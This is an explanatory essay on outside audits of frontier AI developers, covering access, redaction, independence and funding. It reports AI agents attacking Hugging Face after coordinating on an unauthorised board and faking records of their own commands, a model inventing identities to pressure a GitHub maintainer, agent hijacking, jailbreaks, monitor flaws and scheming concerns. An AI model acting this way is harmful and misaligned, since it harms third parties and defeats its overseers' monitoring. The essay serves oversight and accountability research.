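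By contrast, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they describe as relatively lightweight. Anthropic removed nothing from the review, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the process. A review without redactions isn't necessarily better informed than one with many, since the November study lost most of its best evidence to redaction partly because METR had been shown so much.

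### After the attack on Hugging Face

An outsider also made the first public report of the most serious incident of the summer. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face, which had no special access to OpenAI, disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI concluded that a group of its own agents had probably carried it out.

METR then investigated the agents' activity and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were taking part in a hacking evaluation, and METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how its scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

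OpenAI reported the incident in its own technical report on the same day. METR contributed an outside account of how the agents behaved and why. The numbers are easier to trust than the motive, because investigators can count messages but have to interpret what the agents wrote to infer a purpose.

The investigators were also limited by the available evidence because the agents belonged to OpenAI. Outsiders needed the company's cooperation to read the agents' reasoning, and would find it hard to prove that a set of records was complete. In July, METR had published a proposal on what access outsiders might need after such an incident. The title of its own August work includes the word "brief". *Featured Research* lists 22 projects and labels 19 of them, including this investigation, as partnerships. The other three tested models that anyone can download, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek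 and Qwen.

METR has also tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their internal agents, and METR reports new vulnerabilities at both companies.

### Government testers without powers to compel

Two government institutes test frontier models before release. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that mostly develops voluntary standards. CAISI was also called the AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025.

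Neither government gave its institute the power to demand access to models when founding it. In August 2024, the American institute signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after their release. Government testers may have security clearances and classified knowledge of weapons that private evaluators lack, but they have depended on developers' consent for access to models, much as METR has.

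Outside evaluators have still found flaws that developers didn't know about. In 2025, CAISI found two security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that could browse the web and operate a computer for its user. In September, OpenAI said it had initially thought its other protections made the vulnerabilities useless to an attacker. But CAISI combined them with an agent hijacking attack, which plants instructions where an AI agent will read and follow them. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they were logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

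This may be the clearest case of what an outside tester can add. CAISI found flaws that OpenAI hadn't known about. It also corrected OpenAI's reasoning, because OpenAI had considered each protection but hadn't seen how someone could defeat several of them together. Unlike METR's estimate of a growth rate, the result needed little interpretation, because a working attack shows that the protections can be defeated, and OpenAI could repeat it.

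Anthropic gave a similar account the same month, reporting that the two institutes had found ways around the filters that block dangerous requests. These included a universal jailbreak, which is a single method that works for many different requests. Testers also disguised harmful text with ciphers and substituted characters. Anthropic changed the design of its safeguards in response.

These successes came from companies that chose to cooperate. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the institutes access, fixed the problems they found and wrote about it afterwards. Neither company would have broken British or American law in 2025 by refusing. The published cases can't show how often a company has offered too little time, withheld a version of its model or left a finding unfixed. The public record probably makes voluntary testing look better than it is, because the fewest accounts of testing come from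 work with the least cooperative developers.

Government testing can cause its own problems. Bot Mutiny reports Anthropic's account of a UK institute test in which Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real person, the maintainer of a software project on the code-sharing site GitHub, to approve malicious code. The institute said it had investigated and found no evidence of real-world harm. The test revealed something about the model, but the model targeted someone who had never agreed to take part. A state body that tests dangerous abilities needs containment at least as good as the developer's.

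### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

Rival developers are unusual outside evaluators because they have expertise that most evaluators lack and a commercial reason to find faults. In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results that August. Each company turned off some of its external safeguards for these tests. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

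In most of Anthropic's alignment tests, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse. They were much more willing than Claude to help simulated users with harmful projects, including making drugs and planning terrorist attacks, sometimes after only a flimsy excuse. The results were especially useful for GPT-4.1 because OpenAI had released it in April without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model.

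OpenAI found a different weakness in Claude. The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of factual questions designed to provoke invented answers. OpenAI's reasoning models declined far less often but made more mistakes. Deciding which company's models did better requires a value judgement about whether a wrong answer is worse than no answer.

The exercise's design favoured each company's own models, because each company had developed its tests while working on them and may have already trained away the faults that the tests were best at catching. Its rival's models had not been run on those tests before. Anthropic's staff also had more practice with Claude than with OpenAI's models, so a poor score for an OpenAI model could reflect their inexperience rather than a fault in the model. The companies presented the work as a pilot, and its results are not a reliable ranking of the models.

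It also covered models that customers were already using, so it came too late to affect decisions about whether to release them. A developer might reasonably hesitate to show a competitor an unreleased model, or the records that METR later saw at Anthropic. A developer can lose even ordinary access to a rival's products. Weeks before the results appeared, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, although Anthropic said it would continue to allow access for safety evaluations.

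## What must an auditor be allowed to see and to publish?

Outsiders can check a developer's claim only if they can see relevant evidence. They can test a finished model to show that it is good at hacking, but those tests can't show whether the company monitors all its internal agents or whether managers read the test results before approving a release. Different claims require different kinds of access, and developers guard some kinds much more closely than others.

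### From queries to board minutes

Most outside evaluators work through an API, a connection that lets them send requests to a model and read its answers. These queries are good evidence of what a model can do. If Tern, the invented model, writes a sound plan for growing a virus, it can do so whatever else Calder has kept private. Queries are much weaker evidence of what a model can't do, because the evaluators may have failed to draw out an ability it has.

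Auditors with query access sometimes get more than the public does. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI also supplied the model's raw chain of thought, answers to a questionnaire, and a version without the usual safeguards. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR finding that monitors' average catch rate rose from 52% to 80% when they could read a model's reasoning.

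Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in a 2024 paper, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, that auditors can't rigorously evaluate a model only by querying it. Evaluators who have a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can calculate which inputs are likely to make it fail instead of guessing at prompts. They can also study what happens inside the model, or train it further to see whether a hidden ability emerges. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see documents about training and internal tests. Their argument is most persuasive when a developer claims that its model lacks an ability, because trying and failing to train the ability into the model is better evidence than only prompting for it.

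Training records can support claims about how a model came to behave as it does. Charnock and colleagues describe Apollo Research's concern about scheming, in which a model seems to obey while secretly pursuing another goal. Signs of scheming may increase during training and then vanish because the model has stopped writing them down, so tests of the finished model could miss it. Anthropic reported that a technical error had made rewards depend partly on the model's private reasoning in 8% of training episodes, which could teach a model to write reasoning that looks good. Someone testing only the finished model would have had little chance of finding the error.

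To check a claim about a company's internal safeguards, an evaluator usually needs access to the live systems and the people who run them. During a pilot in March 2026, METR found that changing a single setting could cause Anthropic to misclassify an agent's activity, making the company much less likely to monitor it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. Staff can explain such details and say which official procedures people ignore. But they may censor themselves in front of a visitor, so evaluators also need logs to check what staff tell them.

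Governance records, such as incident reports, board minutes and notes of release decisions, can show who approved a model, which no test of the model can, and whether the company followed its own safety framework. Companies have a legal reason to hesitate to share these records, because a court may be able to force an evaluator to hand over what it has seen. Charnock and colleagues give the example of Capital One, a bank that a US federal court ordered to produce a consultant's report on a data breach.

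### What an audit takes on trust

Even an auditor with several kinds of access relies on the company for something. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rank audits by how much confidence they can provide and how little the auditor must take on trust.

At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. They have to trust, for example, that the company has answered their questions fully. Brundage and colleagues, who recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for every frontier developer, called it "the peak of current practices" in January 2026. Most outside assessors at that time used only public information and products. Those with private access worked under one-off contracts, and the developer could strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of their work.

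AAL-2 is the proposed near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Auditors at this level see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risk across the organisation. At AAL-3 they assume even less, and at AAL-4 they can rule out any deception by the company that would affect their conclusions.

Brundage and colleagues say that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack that summer shows one technical obstacle. METR and Redwood Research estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, because software environments had reset or runs had ended early. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had used techniques for faking the record of their own commands. OpenAI couldn't supply a complete and reliable record even though it was cooperating.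 An auditor trying to rule out deception by OpenAI itself would also need to know that the company had altered nothing and left nothing out. There is no established way to prove that for a whole company.

Organisational obstacles include a shortage of qualified auditors and the lack of a body to accredit them. Brundage and colleagues want companies, governments and philanthropists to pay for research on the higher levels and then try them out. METR's autumn study of Anthropic seems to have had roughly AAL-2 access, but it examined one question about the pace of research, whereas an AAL-2 audit would cover the company's risks much more widely.

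### Seven questions about working inside a developer

Embedded assessment is the most developed proposal for moving beyond AAL-1. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have access similar to what senior alignment researchers have, or employees who do the same kind of risk assessment. The paper lists seven questions that the evaluator and developer should settle before work begins.

Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to examine at least how the developer monitors its internal agents, what it prevents those agents from doing, and whether its models are aligned. They also recommend that evaluators gather information from a combination of live systems, staff and documents, so that they can check each source against the others.

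A fixed period on site is easier to staff, but it may end before the evaluators have an answer. METR and Redwood planned two days at OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation and needed six, partly because they asked for a fuller set of transcripts. In the March pilot at Anthropic, one METR employee worked on site for three weeks. Charnock and colleagues prefer a continuous presence, since a company's monitoring and its agents' permissions change constantly. The US nuclear regulator already stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant. Evaluators who work alongside a company for years may become too friendly with it, so the Charnock paper suggests that colleagues who work elsewhere review the findings.

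If evaluators can't stay permanently, someone has to decide when they visit. If the developer decides, it may invite them when it expects a good result. A fixed schedule avoids this but gives the company time to prepare. Visits can also follow a serious incident or a major change in a model's abilities, though outsiders often depend on the developer to tell them about it. Nuclear-safeguards inspectors sometimes arrive unannounced, which would be harder at an AI company that has to arrange vetting and supervised access first.

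The contract has to cover access, security, the evaluators' independence and their protection from lawsuits over good-faith testing. Charnock and colleagues say evaluators should receive any additional information they ask for, unless the developer gives a specific reason to refuse.

The paper considers publication options ranging from total silence to a detailed report, and recommends detailed reports at least every quarter. Developers could redact narrow categories of sensitive information, while evaluators would keep editorial control and say whether a redaction affects their conclusions. The paper also discusses an exit clause, which would let a developer block publication of the findings as long as the public knew an assessment had taken place. This might persuade a nervous company to take part, but the company would be most tempted to use the clause when the findings were bad.

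Their last question is what happens if the developer ignores a serious finding. Evaluators could take it to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or another oversight body, and in extreme cases to a government. METR's public report on the March pilot describes no formal procedure to follow if Anthropic refused to fix a flaw.

Charnock and colleagues conclude that the benefits of embedded assessment substantially outweigh its risks. That seems likely, but their evidence from AI companies comes from a few short exercises at two firms that had agreed to take part.

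### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Reuters reported in October that both companies sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Anthropic then became more open in its negotiations, according to a source in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the announcement in more detail.

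OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Transluce studies how to examine AI systems, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside a model. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes many of the terms, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* relays others from TechCrunch.

| | Anthropic and METR, October | OpenAI and Apollo, November | OpenAI and METR, Transluce and Goodfire, November |
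|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits | Four claims about whether models covertly work against their developers, for agreed models and periods | METR: misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce: OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire: monitoring and debugging of training runs |
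| Length | Anthropic's chief executive promised "ongoing access" in September | Four months | Short pilots. Transluce has six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 |
| Staff contact | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague, outside the forbidden categories | Employees OpenAI has approved. Apollo can suggest others | Transluce can speak to researchers who provide context |
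| Internal messages | Internal tools on a par with those of Anthropic's risk teams | No access to Slack | No access to Slack |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified | Confidential information, including evidence, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo may explain the effect on its conclusions | OpenAI may redact confidential information |
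| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, with restrictions on what Apollo learns from employees | Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will publish some findings |

Anthropic offers auditors considerably better terms, but only METR has them, as the one evaluator in the third of Anthropic's three tiers. SecureBio, in the first tier, works on narrow questions and needs approval to publish. Evaluators in the second tier would see more and could publish without approval.

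If Anthropic adopted an architecture like Astra's looped Transformers, METR could measure how readable the model's reasoning was, but one of Anthropic's exclusions would let the company withhold the design that explained the result.

METR's terms at both companies are still better than those for its June evaluation of Sol, when it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve what it published.

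### Did OpenAI give assessors employee-like access?

On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The November terms come closest to that promise in the access they give to technical material. Apollo can see relevant code, datasets and the results of reinforcement learning runs, including models' reasoning and the rewards they received, and can send queries to checkpoints. Within the agreed subject, this may be close to what an OpenAI researcher would use. In its first assessment, METR can decide what to look for and how to test it, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

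The terms fall furthest short on contact with employees. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all. None can read the company's Slack, where staff discuss their work. Von Arx asks readers to imagine an employee who has no Slack and can discuss company information only with approved colleagues (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

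Apollo is also restricted in how it can use what employees say. For example, if an approved engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for part of a training run, Apollo can publish this only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps from logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule has some justification, because employees can be mistaken and a company deserves a chance to correct them. But Apollo may have to leave out a true statement because OpenAI controls the only other evidence for it.

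Mowshowitz adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. Transluce's intended second project would at least look at how test results inform release decisions. METR also got a narrower assignment than it wanted. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR proposed a broad survey of misalignment, but the agreement covers a single training run.

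OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving assessors deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also presents the programme as support for its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement that technology companies signed in September.

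The four projects look worthwhile, and no law required OpenAI to host them, but they don't meet Altman's pledge. The industry has no agreed standard, but Altman set one when he compared the assessors to employees. OpenAI's own researchers may not see every company secret either, but they can presumably question a colleague without first getting that colleague approved.

### Three dismissals

The approved list matters more because, around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety and alignment employees who had worked with outsiders: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

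Korbak says OpenAI told him he was being fired because of how he had communicated with METR. The company gave no details and put nothing in writing, although talking to METR was part of his job, according to his post as reported in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, implying that he had leaked intellectual property. He denies sharing any, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Wang warned that remaining staff would expect to be fired next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders.

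OpenAI's account is very different. Its statement, printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, says that a thorough investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It says that the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers described in their public letter, and that the decision to fire them had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. OpenAI also says that it forgives good-faith mistakes and prefers to keep employment matters private, so it doesn't say what the three did.

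Outsiders can't settle this dispute from the public record. OpenAI may have had a good reason that it can't properly disclose, or it may have used a vague rule to remove critics. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports the researchers' claim that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, but outsiders can't judge how well he did so without seeing the material.

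Whoever is right, employees who know only that colleagues lost their jobs after a dispute about information and outside evaluators may decide to say less to the next evaluator. In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with external safety organisations. Clear written rules would protect OpenAI's secrets as well as its staff. The researchers also asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside auditors and to preserve its ability to monitor models. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

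### Secrets and security

Developers worry that evaluators will take what they learn to a competitor. The worry is reasonable, because someone who spends months inside a company learns things that aren't in the documents it hands over, such as how its engineers solve problems and which experiments failed. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators, keeping them away from work unrelated to the evaluation, and making them wait before they join a competitor. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. With strong enough restrictions, an evaluator might be less of a risk than an employee who is free to move straight to a competitor.

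Auditors can also be hacked. METR has disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other they systematically probed its public infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. The incidents give developers reason to be cautious about sending secrets to outside organisations, but they also strengthen the case for embedded assessment, in which the secrets can stay on the developer's premises.

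Between 21 July and 11 August, OpenAI let METR and Redwood each send one researcher to test its system for monitoring internal agents. The researchers could see code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They had escorts on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. They still found several new vulnerabilities, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, so strict security needn't make an assessment superficial.

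It is harder to know what to do when the commercial secret is itself the evidence, as with the estimates of algorithmic progress that Anthropic removed from METR's November report. But METR could at least use those estimates to reach its conclusion, which it couldn't have done if auditors were barred from seeing any trade secrets.

Access also takes time and money to use. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood spent roughly $400,000 worth of API credits on AI-assisted analysis alone. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic compares its arrangement with the examiners who work inside large banks, but Krell points out that banks get teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure.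 Six people can investigate a few questions well, but nobody should be reassured if they report no problems in areas they didn't examine.

### What a redacted conclusion can still prove

When a developer removes the evidence from a report, readers can't check the reasoning. They have to treat the conclusion as a kind of expert testimony and consider whether the evaluator is competent, what it saw, and whether it was free to say something unwelcome.

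An auditor can report a flaw credibly while withholding most of the details. METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report on its monitoring system and agreed to publish only a broad summary. According to the summary, agents could have used one flaw to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. Readers can believe this without seeing instructions for the attack, especially as OpenAI says it has patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. They have less reason to trust the repairs, because the evaluators hadn't verified them.

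A finding that nothing is wrong needs more detail. "We found no way around the monitor" may mean that two experts spent a month attacking it or that one person tried for an afternoon. A developer can justifiably keep the attacks secret, but if it also removes the scope, hours, access and number of attempts, the public can't tell how far to trust the result.

Readers also need to know when something has been removed from a report. Suppose 20 of 100 assessments find a serious problem, and developers can delete the problem from 10 of those reports without leaving a trace. Readers will see 90 reports that look clean, and 10 of them, or 11%, will be misleading. If evaluators can flag every important deletion, readers will instead see 80 clean reports, 10 that describe a problem and 10 that carry a warning. Readers can then trust the 80 clean reports much more, even though the flags don't reveal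 what was deleted.

How much auditors tell readers about withheld information has varied. In the OpenAI pilot, METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose redactions, though they expect more openness in future. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four developers shared internal models and private information, and each approved what METR could disclose. Charnock and colleagues note that the public version doesn't mark every omission. By contrast, METR (2025) told readers that the redactions in Anthropic's pilot sabotage report were justified on balance. In its later review of Anthropic's section on automated research, METR didn't assess whether Anthropic had been right to leave out some of the private evidence.

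Anthropic's October terms let METR say publicly whether a redaction was justified. Apollo can explain how OpenAI's redactions affect its conclusions, which is almost as useful. Neither right lets an outsider repeat the analysis, so a mistake that both the evaluator and the developer missed could remain hidden. Brundage and colleagues would reduce this danger by giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to a regulator, who could have other experts check it without making it public.

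## Can auditors be independent of the companies they audit?

Access and a right to publish don't make an auditor independent if the developer decides whether to invite it back. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind two new laws on AI auditors, says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in" (Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). An evaluator in this position may leave out a criticism, even if it doesn't lie or take a bribe.

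### Influence without corruption

METR says that it depends on strong working relationships with developers, and that this affected its report on the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026, both in the project's design and in smaller decisions. It let each company withdraw silently at any point before approving the use of its private information. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

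METR stands by its conclusions, and a careful evaluator might drop a weak and marginal claim about anyone. But METR took no payment for this work, so refusing a developer's money doesn't remove the pressure to stay on good terms with it. A company that expected to look bad could also have withdrawn without readers ever knowing.

A developer that pays its auditor has more influence. It can choose an auditor with a reputation for being easy to work with, or one whose expertise is in the areas where the model is safest. Fees that depend on a favourable result would be easy to ban, but Brundage and colleagues point out that a flat fee isn't enough to make an auditor independent, because the auditor may still believe that its next contract depends on this year's findings.

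Computing credits create a similar dependence. The investigation into the Hugging Face attack used so many credits that few non-profits could easily pay for that many in every investigation. An evaluator that relies on free credits may have to run smaller tests if the developer stops supplying them.

Developers also hire from the small group of people who can evaluate their models. An evaluator who hopes to work at Anthropic has a reason to soften criticism of it. Many experts have already worked for a developer and own shares in it, which can be hard to sell while the company is private. These incentives nearly all favour the developer, though they don't show that any particular evaluator has slanted a result.

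### Who pays the evaluators?

METR relies on donations and says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses a significant amount of free credits from them. It has a small contract with the European AI Office, and the UK AI Security Institute is among its donors. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, once wrote that it was open to limited donations from developers' employees who weren't senior decision-makers. METR's current policy rules out donations from any employee of a frontier developer.

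In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. That is a lot of money for a non-profit evaluator, but Barnes says salaries at AI companies make recruitment expensive. Other research groups rely on large donors too. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving was also a main supporter of FAR.AI, a safety research non-profit that raised over $30 million in commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

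Donations make these groups less dependent on developers but more dependent on a few donors. Many of those donors give because they worry about catastrophic risks from AI, so an evaluator that kept finding little danger might struggle to raise money. That would bias its work towards finding danger, the opposite of the bias a developer's fee would create.

Commercial evaluators can raise money from investors instead. Irregular, which has tested models' hacking abilities for OpenAI and Anthropic, announced $80 million of investment in September 2025. But investors expect a return, and frontier developers are obvious customers. Other professions treat an auditor's independence as doubtful if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. A firm that worked only for frontier developers, and earned the same from each, would need at least seven clients to stay below 15%, and there are barely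 seven such developers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could earn more of their income elsewhere.

Large consultancies such as Accenture wouldn't depend on one developer's audit fee, but they have other business to protect. In December 2025 Accenture announced a partnership with Anthropic to help large companies adopt Claude, so if it audited Anthropic, a damning report could hurt its sales. It would also have to compete with everyone else for the same few specialists.

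### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Nobody has run an experiment on how payment affects AI auditors, but economists have run one on factory auditors. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment, which they ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute had been required to hire a private firm to audit them every year.

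The formal rules for auditors were strict. Each team needed relevant degrees and fresh certification every two years, and a firm could audit the same factory for no more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off a firm for inaccurate reports. But the factories chose and paid their auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $510) on average, while a thorough audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of factory in the study, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements. The regulator considered the reports so unreliable that it reviewed them mostly as a formality.

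The trial covered 473 factories in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new scheme and left the rest to hire auditors as before. In the new scheme, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year. Experts, mostly from engineering colleges and similar institutions, repeated the measurements for a random 20% of visits, usually about six days later. In the second year, the researchers ranked the auditors by accuracy and paid the most accurate third 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate third 35,000.

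The readings for dust from boiler chimneys show what had been going wrong. Duflo and her colleagues counted how many fell just below the legal limit, between 75% and 100% of it:

| Scheme | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Repeat readings just below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Factory chose and paid the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Random assignment and central payment | 39% | 14% |

Auditors under the old scheme apparently wrote down whatever number would let the factory pass. The new scheme removed much, but not all, of this bias in these readings. UChicago Urban Labs reports that, across all pollutants, auditors in the new scheme were 23 percentage points, or 80%, less likely to falsely record a reading as within the limit, which implies a fall from about 29% of readings to 6%.

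Many of the same audit firms worked under both schemes, according to J-PAL, a research centre that runs trials of this kind. A firm could give accurate readings under one scheme and misleading ones under the other, so the improvement didn't come simply from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

The factories then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely the readings vary), and the reductions came from the dirtiest factories. One measure of organic pollution in waste water was about 300 milligrams per litre in factories under the old scheme and 150 under the new one. Average dust levels fell from over 250 parts per million to under 200, still above the legal limit of 150.

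Because the researchers changed the auditors' assignment, source of payment, rate of pay and supervision all at once, the trial can't show which change mattered most. A separate part of the experiment suggests that scrutiny alone isn't enough. Government inspectors visited some factories about three times a year and the others 1.4 times. The extra visits led to more warnings but hardly any additional costly penalties, and pollution didn't fall significantly. Duflo and her colleagues, who described this analysis as preliminary, thought the extra visits had little effect because any punishment was still several steps away.

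The reforms were cheap, at roughly $400 per factory per year for proper audits and $180 for the repeat measurements. According to 3ie, which helped fund the study, Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment and double-checking in January 2015.

### What if nobody knows the true reading?

The trial is good evidence that competent auditors will mislead the public when the companies they audit choose and pay them. It's weaker evidence that the same remedy would work for AI. In a pollution audit, a second expert can sample the same chimney and compare the reading with the legal limit. If the two experts' readings are far apart, the first auditor has to explain the difference.

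With AI, a second evaluator might get a very different result without either having made a mistake. For instance, METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon varied hugely depending on how METR scored cheating. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet produced auditing criteria for frontier AI that are both widely accepted and detailed enough. Paying auditors for accuracy would therefore be risky, because in practice it would mean paying them to agree with whoever checked their work. An auditor who noticed a danger that the checker had missed could lose money for reporting it.

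Random assignment would also be harder in frontier AI than it was in Gujarat, where hundreds of factories needed much the same measurements and more auditors volunteered than the trial could use. Frontier AI has a few developers and a few evaluators with very different skills, so random assignment might send a biology specialist to inspect the monitoring of coding agents.

Some parts of an AI audit are factual checks like a chimney reading, though, such as whether Calder, the invented developer, ran its biology filter on every account, or whether it finished its tests before the release. A second team could recheck a random sample of these facts, and the auditor's pay could depend on getting them right. For a judgement such as "the remaining risk is low", two teams could work separately from the same evidence and publish how far they disagreed.

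### Enron and Boeing

Financial auditing shows the risk of letting auditors sell other services to the companies they audit. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron and also earned millions in consulting fees from it. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, write that Andersen ignored signs of fraud rather than risk upsetting a valuable client. Enron collapsed in 2001. The next year, Congress restricted the consulting that auditors could do for companies they audit and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to set standards for auditors, inspect their work and punish them.

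Congress let companies keep paying their own auditors, so the American reform was milder than the one in Gujarat. It could also build on decades of accounting rules about what counts as revenue or debt. PCAOB inspectors can open an auditor's files and check the work against those rules. A similar body for AI would have to write many of the rules before it could enforce them.

In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees do some certification work on its behalf, partly because manufacturers have more specialists than the FAA does. Boeing's employees did much of this work for the 737 MAX. The aircraft had new flight-control software that could push its nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. In a settlement with US prosecutors, Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the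 FAA about the software.

The FAA had the authority to examine the software more closely, but it relied partly on Boeing to tell it what needed examining. Anyone who audits an AI developer faces the same difficulty, because the developer knows what has changed since the last model. Flying became much safer over the decades in which the FAA used delegation, so the crashes don't prove that delegation always fails. But the FAA had accident records and agreed measures. Its guidance, for example, treats a catastrophic failure as acceptably rare if it would happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for a frontier model, and in the United States no agency has to certify a model before its release.

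### Proposed remedies

Koivula and Tlaie want developers to pay into a shared fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. They suggest 0.05% of each company's capital spending on general-purpose AI:

0.0005 × $19 billion ≈ $10 million

0.0005 × $100 billion = $50 million

These were roughly the smallest and largest budgets of the top companies at the time. An independent non-profit would run the fund and rotate assessors after a set period. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, also favours pooled payment, because she fears a repeat of bond rating before 2008, when bond sellers could shop around for a good rating. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed the idea.

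A funding pool would stop a developer from rewarding a lenient auditor with another contract, but developers might still influence auditors as a group. Koivula and Tlaie propose that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, provide the initial funding. A company that could withdraw its contribution would still have some leverage, so compulsory payments would be safer.

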